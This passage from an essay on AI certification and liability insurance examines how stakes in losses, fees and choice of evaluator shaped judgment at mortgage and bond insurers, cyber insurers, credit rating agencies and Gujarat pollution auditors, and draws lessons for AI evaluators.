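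A first-loss buyer paid in its own money on the first day, so in the earlier example it could lose $25 million, while the manager could lose only income it hadn't yet received. AIUC's commission is closer to the manager's fee.

### What happened when the law required a stake

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required whoever packages loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the risk. For commercial mortgages, a B-piece buyer can hold that share instead, but must keep it for at least five years. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, compared loans covered by the rule with exempt loans, which made up about 60% of the market, before and after the rule took effect.

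The covered loans became safer. Their loan-to-value ratios were about 3.6 percentage points lower, and the properties' income covered the payments by a wider margin. They also ran into trouble less often than their visible features would predict, which suggests that lenders were checking things the data don't show. But their interest rates rose by about 0.47 percentage points, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Furfine found that lenders seemed to hurry loans into securities in the months before the rule took effect, so some of the weakest loans may have moved into the comparison period. The draft dates from August 2018, too early to show how the loans would do in a downturn.

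Investors seem to value this kind of stake. Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi (2021) report that investors accept lower returns on commercial mortgage securities when the retained share is entirely the first-loss slice. A holder of that slice loses more from each bad loan than a holder of 5% of every slice. Buyers of AI certificates might likewise pay more for one backed by a stake that absorbs the first claims, if they could see the terms.

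A more recent study makes the stake look less reliable. *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?* (Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues, 2025) examines another kind of commercial property security, in a market worth more than $100 billion. The sponsors, which assemble the deals, keep all of the riskiest slices, far more than the law requires. Yet part of the investors' good results came from sponsors buying troubled loans out of the pool at full price. The loss then fell outside the pool, so the securities looked healthy despite the troubled loans.

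Investors in the pool may not mind, as long as the sponsor can afford to keep doing it. But the pool's record will mislead anyone who uses it to judge how well the sponsor picks loans. An AI carrier could misjudge a certifier in the same way if developers quietly compensated customers themselves to avoid claims that might endanger their certificates.

### Mortgage insurers at the end of the housing boom

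American home buyers who put down less than 20% usually have to pay for insurance that protects the lender. Before 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-chartered companies that dominated the market, could buy such loans only if a private party, normally a mortgage insurer, shared the risk. The insurer covered the first 20% to 30% of the loan. If the insurer refused, Fannie and Freddie generally couldn't buy the loan, so the insurer had roughly the power of a compulsory certifier with its own money at risk. The industry's trade association called its members a "second set of eyes".

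*Moral Hazard during the Housing Boom* (Bhutta and Keys, 2022) found that these insurers covered more high-risk loans just as the boom was ending, without raising their prices and despite knowing that the danger had grown. A 2018 draft, *Eyes Wide Shut?*, gives the details. New cover grew by nearly 50% in 2007, and grew fastest where the industry's own research found that house prices were most likely to fall. Cover for borrowers with both weak credit scores and down payments of 5% or less almost doubled. The seven largest insurers all behaved similarly.

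Mortgage insurance premiums barely changed between 1996 and 2008. They depended mainly on the size of the down payment, and in 2006 MGIC, one of the largest insurers, charged a borrower with a credit score of 620 the same as one with a score of 800. *The Impact of Credit Risk Mispricing on Mortgage Lending* (Kahn and Kay, 2019) likewise found that before 2008 premiums didn't vary with loan characteristics that predicted default.

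The insurers also stopped reviewing most of the loans. They refused more than 10% of applications in 1996 and less than 3% by the mid-2000s. They let lenders approve insurance on their behalf, and MGIC automatically accepted any loan that Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software had approved. From 2005 to 2007, more than a quarter of the loans MGIC insured qualified this way despite falling outside its published guidelines. One industry executive said the goal was to answer lenders within two to three minutes. MGIC kept its written standard but applied a lower one in practice, which loss-linked revenue is supposed to prevent.

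In 2008 claims were more than twice the industry's premiums. Three of the eight insurers failed and couldn't pay in full, and the industry lost over 90% of its market value. The others survived partly by cancelling policies after borrowers had defaulted. In 2008 and 2009, some refused 20% to 25% of claims, saying the loan had never been eligible, while still collecting premiums from equally ineligible borrowers who hadn't stopped paying. An insurer that can do this has less reason to check a loan in advance.

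### Why a stake didn't make them careful

An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, and it can't lose more than it has. Bhutta and Keys use a simple model to show how this affects prices. Let *R* be the premium income an insurer needs to break even, *x* the chance of a housing crash, *D* the claims it would owe in a crash, and *W* its capital. Then

(1 − *x*) × *R* = *x* × min(*D*, *W*).

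The right-hand side contains the smaller of *D* and *W* because the insurer pays no more than it owes and can pay no more than it has. Suppose a crash has a 5% chance and would bring $25 billion in claims. An insurer with enough capital to pay them all needs about $1.3 billion in premiums to break even. An insurer with $2.5 billion of capital, a ratio close to the industry's at the end of 2006, needs $130 million.

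The thinly funded insurer hasn't made a mistake in this example. It charges the correct price for the claims it will actually pay, and that price is a tenth of what the cover ought to cost. It can undercut a sound competitor by 90% and still expect to break even. (The model's crash is extreme, since every borrower defaults and lenders recover nothing, but a milder one produces the same kind of discount whenever claims exceed capital.)

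If nobody cares whether a mortgage insurer can pay claims, the weakest insurer wins the business. Lenders chose the insurer but sold the loan soon afterwards. Borrowers paid the premiums, but the insurance didn't protect them. Fannie and Freddie would have suffered from an insurer's failure, but their investors assumed that the government stood behind them, so neither company faced much pressure to be selective about insurers. State regulators required only $1 of capital for every $25 of risk and allowed dividends that left insurers well short of their intended reserves. Bhutta and Keys estimate that about 18% of premiums went into reserves in 2006, compared with a regulatory target of 50%. MGIC's annual dividend had risen tenfold in a few years.

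Competition pushed in the same direction. In the mid-2000s, many buyers avoided mortgage insurance by taking out a second loan for the down payment, and the share of home purchases with insurance fell from about 25% to below 15%. The investors who funded those second loans pulled back in late 2006, when they began to see the danger. Mortgage insurers then took back some of the business, writing nearly three new policies in a neighbourhood for every ten second loans that disappeared there. In early 2007, MGIC's chief executive told investors that its pricing had not changed.

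Another possible explanation is that the insurers were wrong about house prices, as the rating agencies were, but this fits poorly with what they wrote at the time. In autumn 2006 one insurer's chief risk officer reported that the housing market was undoubtedly cooling, and the company's index of risky cities proved quite accurate. Nobody has published the insurers' loss forecasts, so they may have expected prices to fall but underestimated the resulting losses.

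Pressure from Fannie and Freddie is harder to dismiss. About 90% of the growth in 2007 came from loans the two companies bought, and growth was much weaker just above $417,000, the largest loan they could buy. But insurers had also become less selective about larger loans, and the large loans they insured in 2007 went bad about as often as the smaller ones. Bhutta and Keys conclude that both the insurers and the two companies had to be willing. The riskiest lending shrank where there was no government-backed buyer.

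A third possibility is that the insurers were already doomed and gambled on a recovery. This may be what happened in late 2007, when they kept writing policies as their share prices collapsed, but the growth began about six months before the collapse.

A procurement officer who only needs a certificate on file could act as Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac did. If nobody asks who would pay a large claim, the cheapest certificate that counts as insured will be enough.

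### Bond insurers

A bond insurer promises to make a bond's payments if the issuer can't. Ambac and MBIA, the two best known, started in the 1970s by insuring the bonds of American cities and states, which rarely default. Both companies had AAA ratings, and any bond they guaranteed took on the same rating. The guarantee therefore both certified the bond and insured it, and the insurer bore the loss if the issuer defaulted.

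Ambac and MBIA later began guaranteeing mortgage securities and the top slices of CDOs. At the end of 2007, Ambac guaranteed more than $500 billion of debt and MBIA more than $650 billion, and each had around $15 billion to pay claims. Losses of 2% or 3% on those guarantees would have used up that money. Some $30 billion of MBIA's guarantees covered CDOs backed at least partly by mortgage securities, about twice what it had to pay all claims.

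Ambac lost more than $8 billion over 2007 and 2008, and MBIA more than $4 billion. Both lost their AAA ratings in 2008, and after that hardly anyone wanted a new guarantee from them. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Some banks that had bought guarantees on CDOs settled for a fraction of the amount they had insured.

It would be hard to give an evaluator a much larger stake than bond insurers had. A bond insurer depended on its own credit rating, so after a bad enough mistake it would lose its business as well as having to pay the claims. But Ambac and MBIA guaranteed only slices of debt that they expected never to lose anything, so they had no steady run of small claims from which to learn that their assumptions were wrong. They also relied on much the same data and models as the agencies that rated the CDOs. Premiums on such safe-looking debt were small. At 0.1% a year, a $1 billion guarantee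 earns $1 million annually, so a 10% loss equals 100 years of premiums.

Assured Guaranty, a competitor of Ambac and MBIA, had largely stayed away from mortgage CDOs. It kept selling guarantees through the crisis and bought another bond insurer, FSA, in 2009. Its better judgment suggests that the risk could have been foreseen. Because all three insurers faced the same kind of stake, it also shows that the stake alone did little to determine how well they judged risk.

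The guarantees on city and state bonds, which had made up most of the business for decades, held up far better. Bearing losses seems to have worked reasonably well there, though municipal bonds default so rarely that even a mediocre evaluator would have looked good.

### Cyber insurers

Cyber insurers pay for stolen data, ransom demands and business lost during an attack, so they have reason to care how well their customers protect themselves. For years they relied on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff treat this history as a warning in their 2025 paper on lessons for AI from cybersecurity.

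After ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers raised prices steeply and began turning away applicants that lacked basic protections. Trout reports that they came to agree on certain requirements, including a second proof of identity at login and software that monitors a company's computers for intruders. Many also stopped relying on the annual questionnaire and now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, partly with help from cloud providers that already hold much of the information.

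This is the most encouraging of the four cases, and it involved frequent losses that arrived quickly. An attack usually produces a claim within weeks, and an insurer with thousands of customers can compare those with a given protection to those without it. But the insurers tightened their standards only after they had lost a lot of money.

Prices began to fall again in 2023 as more insurers competed for customers. The effect on security requirements depends on whether insurers price the risk properly. Suppose a protection costs a customer $20,000 a year and prevents $30,000 of claims. A strict insurer requires it and charges $100,000, so the customer pays $120,000 in total. A lenient insurer that doesn't require it should charge $130,000 to cover the extra claims, so the customer does better with the strict one. But if the lenient insurer cuts its price to $110,000 to win business, the customer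 will switch to it.

The strict insurer can win the customer back by cutting its price by a little over $10,000, or by dropping the requirement and taking on $30,000 of extra claims. If it expects to pay those claims, it will cut the price and keep the requirement. It will drop the requirement if it doubts that the protection works, or if the person making the decision earns a bonus on sales and will have left the job before the claims arrive. Insurers competing on price should therefore be most likely to drop precautions whose benefits are uncertain or slow to appear.

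This fits what seems to have happened. In January 2026, after more than two years of falling prices, Trout still described agreement on the basic requirements. But that agreement doesn't show how closely insurers check the requirements, or what they will overlook for a customer they badly want. Early AI safeguards will probably have a much weaker track record than a login check, so they would be among the first requirements insurers dropped in a price war.

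Cyber insurers have also reduced liability in ways that may increase harm. After an attack, some supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of what went wrong could help someone prove negligence. The customer is then less likely to fix the problem. Trout thinks only the law can solve this, for example by requiring companies to disclose breaches. An AI certifier that shared in insured losses would have the same reason to keep findings secret, even though the next developer it tested might need them.

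### What separated good judgment from bad

The table compares the groups on the conditions that seem to have mattered most. First-loss buyers appear twice because their position changed so much.

| Group | How soon mistakes showed | Who carried the loss | Money behind the stake | Pressure to win business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-loss buyers before 2004 | One bad loan was enough | The buyer | Paid in full at the start | Low, with few rivals |
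| First-loss buyers from 2004 | Often after they had resold | Often CDO investors | Mostly other people's | High |
| Mortgage insurers | Only when house prices fell widely | The insurer, until it ran out | Thin | High |
| Bond insurers | Almost never before 2007 | The insurer, until it ran out | 2% to 3% of the debt guaranteed | High in mortgage securities |
| Cyber insurers | Within weeks or months | Insurers and their reinsurers | Enough so far | Varies with prices |

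The traditional first-loss buyers did well on every count. Mortgage and bond insurers kept the risk, but this helped little because they couldn't have paid for a crash and had no small losses to learn from. The table covers only a few well-known cases, scholars have studied two of them mainly because they went wrong, and several of the conditions changed together, so it shouldn't be read as a formula.

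Nuclear power is evidence that insurers can estimate risk well without frequent losses. Trout reports that insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious reactor accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while the figure in the latest government study was 1 in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, even though they had very few accidents to go on.

The market's structure may explain some of this. American nuclear insurers share liability risks through a single pool, and the operators jointly own a mutual that covers other risks, so no insurer could gain customers by assuming that accidents were rarer. By contrast, mortgage insurers that knew house prices were likely to fall had strong reason not to charge for that risk. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers a good share of the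 credit, but the plants also have a demanding government regulator, and the insurers' effect is hard to separate from the regulator's.

For frontier AI, Trout therefore recommends one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers a few large developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The bond and mortgage insurers were also specialists, which made them more fragile because they had no other business to absorb the losses. The absence of rivals who could undercut the insurer probably matters more than its specialisation. But a single insurer could still badly misjudge the risk, and there would be no competitor like Assured Guaranty to estimate it better.

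Trout argues that insurers have the most room to improve safety where harms are catastrophic, but the cyber case suggests that they learn to judge risks from frequent claims, which catastrophes don't provide. A certifier that covers both could judge small, frequent harms well and catastrophes poorly without anyone noticing. False refund promises would bring it a steady supply of small claims, and it would learn from them much as cyber insurers did from ransomware. A flaw shared by thousands of agents would cause losses all at once, like a national fall in house prices. Until then, testing for it would only make a certifier's costs higher than its rivals'.

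## What the credit rating reforms after 2008 changed

Mortgage and bond insurers had to pay claims when American house prices fell. The rating agencies had graded much of the same debt but did not have to cover losses on it. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tried to make bad ratings expensive for the agencies by exposing them to more lawsuits and penalties.

The Act and a European Union regulation of 2013 also dealt with disclosure, the separation of analysts from sales staff, competition, and the use of ratings in other rules. Neither stopped issuers from paying for their own ratings. Congress asked for a system in which an outside body would choose the agency to rate structured securities, but the SEC never set one up.

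### Reforms that left the fee alone

Rule 17g-5, the main American rule on rating agencies' conflicts of interest, dates from 2007. It treats an issuer's fee as a conflict that the agency must disclose and manage, but bans some other conflicts outright. For example, an agency may not issue or maintain a rating for a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the last fiscal year. The SEC reasons that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial towards a client whose departure would hurt it that badly (SEC, 2026).

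The cap limits how far an agency depends on one client, but a team inside the agency can depend on that client much more. Suppose CDO ratings bring in 20% of an agency's revenue, and 40% of that comes from one bank. The bank supplies only 8% of the agency's total revenue, so it stays under the cap, but the CDO team would be in serious trouble without it.

Since 2010 the rule has also required the bank behind a structured security to share information with agencies it didn't hire, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. In principle, a rival could then expose an inflated rating, as Egan-Jones seems to have done with S&P's, but the rival would earn no fee. In November 2025 three industry groups asked the SEC to drop disclosure requirements meant for unsolicited ratings, saying the requirements had hurt the market for commercial mortgage securities (Ivey, 2025, *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures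 for Unsolicited Ratings*).

Dodd-Frank required the SEC to write rules that keep sales and marketing out of rating decisions, but the SEC didn't finish them until August 2014. In the meantime, its examiners found that four smaller agencies had failed to separate sales and marketing from ratings, and that one large agency and five smaller ones hadn't followed their own rating methods, Carrier Management (2013) reported. More recently, Britain's financial regulator found similar weaknesses, including monitoring of commercial interests and conflicts that was procedural rather than substantive, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review*. An agency can easily satisfy a separation rule on paper, and its analysts can still know who the big clients are without being told by sales staff.

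Encouraging competition produced new rating agencies, but they were paid by issuers and depended on a handful of clients. Two small American agencies, LACE and Realpoint, charged subscribers. Their successors, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar, moved towards charging issuers, and the SEC temporarily exempted both from the 10% cap so that they could compete with the large agencies. When the SEC extended the exemptions, KBRA and Morningstar were relying heavily on the few banks that arranged commercial mortgage deals.

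The European regulation introduced rotation, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from pieces of other securities. After four years, an agency must stop rating new ones backed by the same originator's assets, and it cannot resume for a period as long as its contract lasted, up to four years. Rotation should make agencies less tempted to please a client in order to win later deals. But the rule exempts small agencies, and banks had largely stopped issuing these securities by the time it took effect, so it has barely been tested.

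Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules, so that issuers would have less reason to buy a rating that nobody believed. This requirement didn't bind the states, which regulate insurers. State regulators had already replaced ratings with loss estimates for mortgage securities, but they still rely on ratings for most other bonds.

### The agencies refuse

The repeal of an exemption called Rule 436(g) came closest to making the agencies pay for their mistakes. An accountant, engineer or other expert whose work appears in the offering documents for a public issue has to consent to being named there, and by consenting accepts liability under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933. If investors sue over a misleading statement, the burden is on the expert to prove that it was careful.

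From 1982 the SEC exempted recognised rating agencies from this liability. In October 2009 it asked for comments on ending the exemption, and it published 11 replies. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), reports that five replies came from employees or consultants of the four main agencies, and that all five opposed the change. Some hinted that the agencies would withhold consent, and two lawyers writing for Moody's warned of "crushing liability". Large investors, including California's public pension fund, wanted the exemption ended. Congress repealed it in Dodd-Frank, with effect from 22 July 2010.

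In the days around the repeal, S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS announced that they wouldn't let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents. For most corporate bonds this was only an inconvenience, because the issuer could leave the rating out. But if the sale of an asset-backed security depended on a rating, the SEC's rules required the documents to disclose it. Without the agency's consent, the issuer couldn't disclose the rating and so couldn't lawfully sell the security to the public.

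Public asset-backed offerings stopped on 22 July. Ford's finance company had reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans the day before (Asset Securitization Report, *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*). The SEC relented almost immediately. Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that SEC staff would let issuers omit the ratings for six months, and Ford's sale went ahead.

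The six months were meant to give everyone time to adapt, but the agencies were still refusing in November. SEC staff then extended the relief "pending further notice" in a letter to Ford's lawyers, *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC, Ford Credit Auto Receivables Two LLC* (2010). Without the extension, an industry group said, the whole public securitisation market would have closed in late January, according to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC Extends No Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal*.

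The agencies had a clear financial reason to refuse. S&P could earn $425,000 for rating a $1 billion corporate issue. If investors lost 10% of their money and the agency had to pay them back, it would owe $100 million. With a 0.43% chance of having to pay that much, the expected payout would exceed the fee. An agency could in theory have charged more, but issuers had no need to pay extra if the SEC was going to let them omit the rating.

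The Massachusetts office thought the SEC had given in too quickly. In its view, the SEC could have given the market time to price the new liability, or approved new agencies willing to accept it. Lawyers and accountants were already subject to Section 11, and people had predicted since the law was passed that it would stifle finance. According to a legal treatise cited in the letter, nobody won a substantial sum under Section 11 in its first 30 years.

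I think the comparison with accountants also shows why the agencies could refuse consent. The law requires audited accounts in the offering documents, so an accountant who refuses loses the job. A rating agency that refused lost very little, because it still earned its fee and investors could still look up the rating outside the offering documents, where including it would have exposed the agency to liability.

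The European regulation took a narrower approach to liability. An investor or issuer can claim damages if an agency broke one of a list of rules, deliberately or through gross negligence, and the breach affected the rating. Investors must also show they reasonably relied on the rating. Nobody can claim damages just because a careful forecast turned out wrong. But unlike the American reform, the regulation lets an issuer sue over a rating that was too low.

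### Were the ratings more accurate or just lower?

Other parts of Dodd-Frank's liability reform survived. Previously, an investor suing a rating agency for fraud had to show that the agency knew its rating was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Now it can be enough to show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The SEC can also suspend an agency from rating a whole class of securities if its ratings prove inaccurate.

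Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested whether these threats improved ratings. They compared ratings before and after the Act, using 26,625 rating announcements on American corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012. They excluded financial companies and held constant the issuer's profits, debts, size and other characteristics.

Ratings fell relative to what those characteristics predicted. The odds that a bond would get a speculative rating (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the Act. If half of a group of bonds would have been rated speculative before, about 54% would be afterwards. The odds of a false warning, which Dimitrov and colleagues define as a speculative rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

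Investors also seem to have taken downgrades less seriously.

| Average price change around a downgrade | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company's bonds | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| The company's shares, relative to the market | −2.46% | −1.25% |

Investors' reactions to upgrades didn't change significantly. This is consistent with agencies downgrading partly to protect themselves, since investors who know this learn less from each downgrade.

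The false-warning figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most speculative bonds don't default within a year even when they are rated correctly. An agency that lowers its ratings will therefore nearly always give more "false warnings" by this measure. The results held when Dimitrov and colleagues allowed two years for a default and counted only lower ratings. But no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study couldn't have detected an improvement in predicting such defaults. The market reactions are better evidence that ratings became less informative, though the result for shares is only weakly significant.

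Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a speculative rating more than doubled in the quarter of industries where Fitch had the smallest share, and did not change significantly in the rest. If the lower ratings had been a healthy correction of earlier inflation, they should have fallen most where inflation had been worst, which on Becker and Milbourn's account was in industries where Fitch had a large share. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude instead that S&P and Moody's became overcautious where they had the most valuable reputations to protect. That interpretation depends on Fitch's share being a good measure of how valuable those reputations were, which Bae and colleagues' result puts in doubt.

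Another explanation for the Fitch pattern is that an agency that rates an issuer too low risks losing its business, and that risk is smaller when the issuer has few other agencies to go to. If so, the legal penalty changed ratings where issuers had little choice of agency but had almost no effect where they could easily switch, which is where leniency was the bigger worry.

The recession is the obvious alternative explanation. Average ratings actually rose after the Act as companies recovered, so the finding of lower ratings depends on the controls for companies' finances. Dimitrov and colleagues checked the 2001 recession and found that ratings became more conservative then too, but they found no sign that reputation was the cause, and investors didn't react less to downgrades. The change in ratings around Dodd-Frank also looked larger when they dated it from the final law than from earlier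 drafts of the bill. I find this evidence fairly persuasive for corporate bonds, but the study doesn't cover structured securities, where ratings had been most inflated.

Excessive caution also affects the companies being rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that after the Act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less than similar companies with no rating, apparently because another downgrade would have cost them so much.

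*The Game Changer* (2021) is more favourable to the reforms. When S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, its issuer could buy a third rating, usually from Fitch, to break the tie. After Dodd-Frank, issuers did this less often, and the third rating had much less effect on their borrowing costs. This doesn't contradict Dimitrov and colleagues, because it concerns how issuers use ratings, not how accurate the ratings are. It suggests that making a favourable rating less useful can reduce rating shopping without frightening the agency into caution.

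### Private ratings for insurers

The argument over inflated ratings has since moved to private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. These lenders can often get private ratings, which the agency shows only to the client and a few others.

Insurers want these ratings because a safer grade lowers their capital charges. The NAIC, the state regulators' association, sorts their investments into six grades, and an unrated loan normally gets the worst. The insurer can ask the NAIC's own valuation office to assess the loan, or use a recognised agency's rating, which automatically becomes an NAIC grade. The automatic route covers roughly 80% of the bonds and similar investments that American insurers hold, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

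The number of privately rated securities held by American insurers rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023. An NAIC study found that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches, or rating steps, higher than the valuation office's grades. The gap was 3 notches for the smaller agencies and 1.9 for the larger ones. Of the 109 securities that switched in 2023 from a grade set by the valuation office to one based on a private rating, 80% moved up and 4% moved down.

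In May 2025 Fitch cited the study in a report critical of its smaller rivals. KBRA accused Fitch of using "statistically unsound" research to win business. The NAIC had already withdrawn the study for "further editorial work". These details come from Financial Times articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency, submitted to a regulator.

The gap doesn't prove inflation, because the valuation office may be too strict. An insurer with a fair grade from that office also has no reason to buy a rating unless it expects a better one, so rating shopping would produce results like the 109 securities even if every agency was honest. But the insurer benefits under the capital rules either way. A more recent study points the same way as the NAIC's work. It found private-credit ratings systematically too favourable, according to the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment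 risk, study finds* (2026).

KBRA has defended its record in *Private and Public Ratings* (2026), which reports that the two kinds of rating have been about equally stable, scoring 96.1% and 96% on the agency's own measure. These scores address concerns about volatility more than concerns about inflated ratings, because a rating that starts three notches too high and never changes still counts as stable.

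Egan-Jones is now at the centre of the dispute. Its main clients were once investors, but it now advertises private ratings to institutions that want to raise money. In 2024 it issued more than 3,600 ratings with about 20 analysts, or some 180 per analyst. In December 2025 it asked the SEC for an exemption from the 10% cap because one insurance company had ordered so many ratings.

The SEC refused in March 2026. It had found in 2022 that Egan-Jones had broken the same rule, and it noted that outsiders can't spot problems with ratings they never see. In August it also declined to let Egan-Jones return to rating asset-backed securities and government debt after a 2013 ban. The cap limited how much Egan-Jones could depend on one insurer, which most of the reforms did not do, but it didn't address why the insurer might want a high rating.

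European rules on rating agencies largely exempt private ratings that only the client sees. The European Securities and Markets Authority has issued a call for evidence, and Scope's submission of May 2026 included eight articles and reports about private credit or the agencies that rate it, one of them headlined "European regulators question private ratings' future". In the United States, SEC staff still have to report each year on the agencies' competition, transparency and conflicts of interest. Their latest report came out in April 2026, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The SEC now monitors the agencies far more closely than it did in 2006, though for many of the same problems.

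### A strict rating that many insurers ignored

A rating agency can become stricter without a new law. A.M. Best rates the financial strength of insurers and charges them for it. In 2006, after hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma the year before, it began to demand more capital from insurers exposed to natural catastrophes. American insurance regulators didn't add a catastrophe charge to their own capital formula until 2017.

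Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, compared the two and found that A.M. Best judged catastrophe risk sooner and more accurately. The tougher standard and the hurricane losses together lowered exposed insurers' ratings by about 40% of a notch on average, each accounting for around half.

Insurers that sell to businesses responded by moving away from Florida, the riskiest region, and those that had faced a downgrade had lower losses relative to premiums from 2010 to 2022. Insurers that sell to households mostly accepted the downgrade and took on more catastrophe risk. Business customers care whether their insurer can pay, and a one-notch downgrade was associated with about 6% lower premium growth for their insurers. Households barely reacted to downgrades, probably because state guarantee funds pay many of their claims if an insurer fails.

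A.M. Best's record suggests that an evaluator can be strict with the companies that pay it. But its strictness made insurers safer only where customers used the rating. An AI certifier with a high bar would have the same problem if buyers ignored its certifications because they expected someone else to pay for the damage.

### Penalties in one direction

In 2026, banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly lobbying rating agencies to give both companies investment-grade ratings. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* warned the agencies that "if they say no, no one will thank them", but everyone would blame them if they said yes and were wrong. Fees encourage an agency to rate too generously and the fear of blame discourages it, so the agency may be too lenient or too harsh depending on which is stronger.

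An AI evaluator that pays for wrong passes would face a similar balance. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is weak. A wrong pass costs it $300,000, and a wrong failure costs it $100,000 because a good client leaves. The expected cost is $30,000 for passing the system and $90,000 for failing it, so the evaluator passes it. The figures here and below are invented.

If the penalty for a wrong pass rises to $1.9 million, passing the system has an expected cost of $190,000, so the evaluator would rather fail it, even though it has a 90% chance of being good. If another $50,000 of testing would settle the question, the penalty improves accuracy as intended, because the evaluator will pay for the testing rather than accept the larger expected loss from risking either mistake.

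But suppose wrongly failing a system costs the evaluator only $20,000, perhaps because the developer has no other evaluator to use. Failing the system then has an expected cost of $18,000, which is less than the $50,000 cost of extra testing, so the evaluator fails it without finding out whether it is any good. A large penalty for wrong passes therefore leads to better testing only if wrong failures are expensive too.

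The evaluator can also refuse to certify anyone, as the rating agencies refused to be quoted. If 4% of even its most careful passes turn out to be wrong, the expected penalty is $76,000 per pass. That is more than the $60,000 certification fee in the earlier example, so the evaluator loses money on the average certificate unless it can raise its price.

AIUC is far from this position. Because its stake is capped, it has more reason to worry about turning customers away than about wrongly certifying one system. A larger stake would make it stricter, but too large a stake would lead it to fail good systems or stop certifying risky kinds of agent altogether.

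An insurer that pays for the evaluation also loses business when the evaluation is too strict, but it may not notice. Weak systems that pass eventually produce claims, while safe systems that are rejected have no claims record to show the mistake. The insurer could get some evidence of these mistakes by covering a few of the rejected systems at a high premium and counting their claims.

Refusals would be most damaging if the law required a certificate before a developer could release a system. If every evaluator refused to accept liability at once, the government would have to delay releases or waive the liability. The SEC faced a similar choice in 2010 and granted a waiver in less than a day. Lawmakers who want evaluators to be liable would do better to decide in advance what happens if none will accept liability.

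## Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer

Most reforms after 2008 left issuers free to choose their own rating agency. A bigger change would be to have the developer still fund the evaluation but let someone else choose and pay the evaluator. The evaluator would then get no extra work by being lenient, so it might stay honest without any stake in losses. The best evidence for this comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

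### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

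Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
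- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

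The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant, dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, and averaging the results. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors weren't expecting it.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges' checks found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%.

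Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new one. The result therefore isn't explained by honest firms being more likely to volunteer. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

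Plants in the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

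Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy started a year later, which gives a rough idea of its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system, but not under the old one. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have caused part of the jump.

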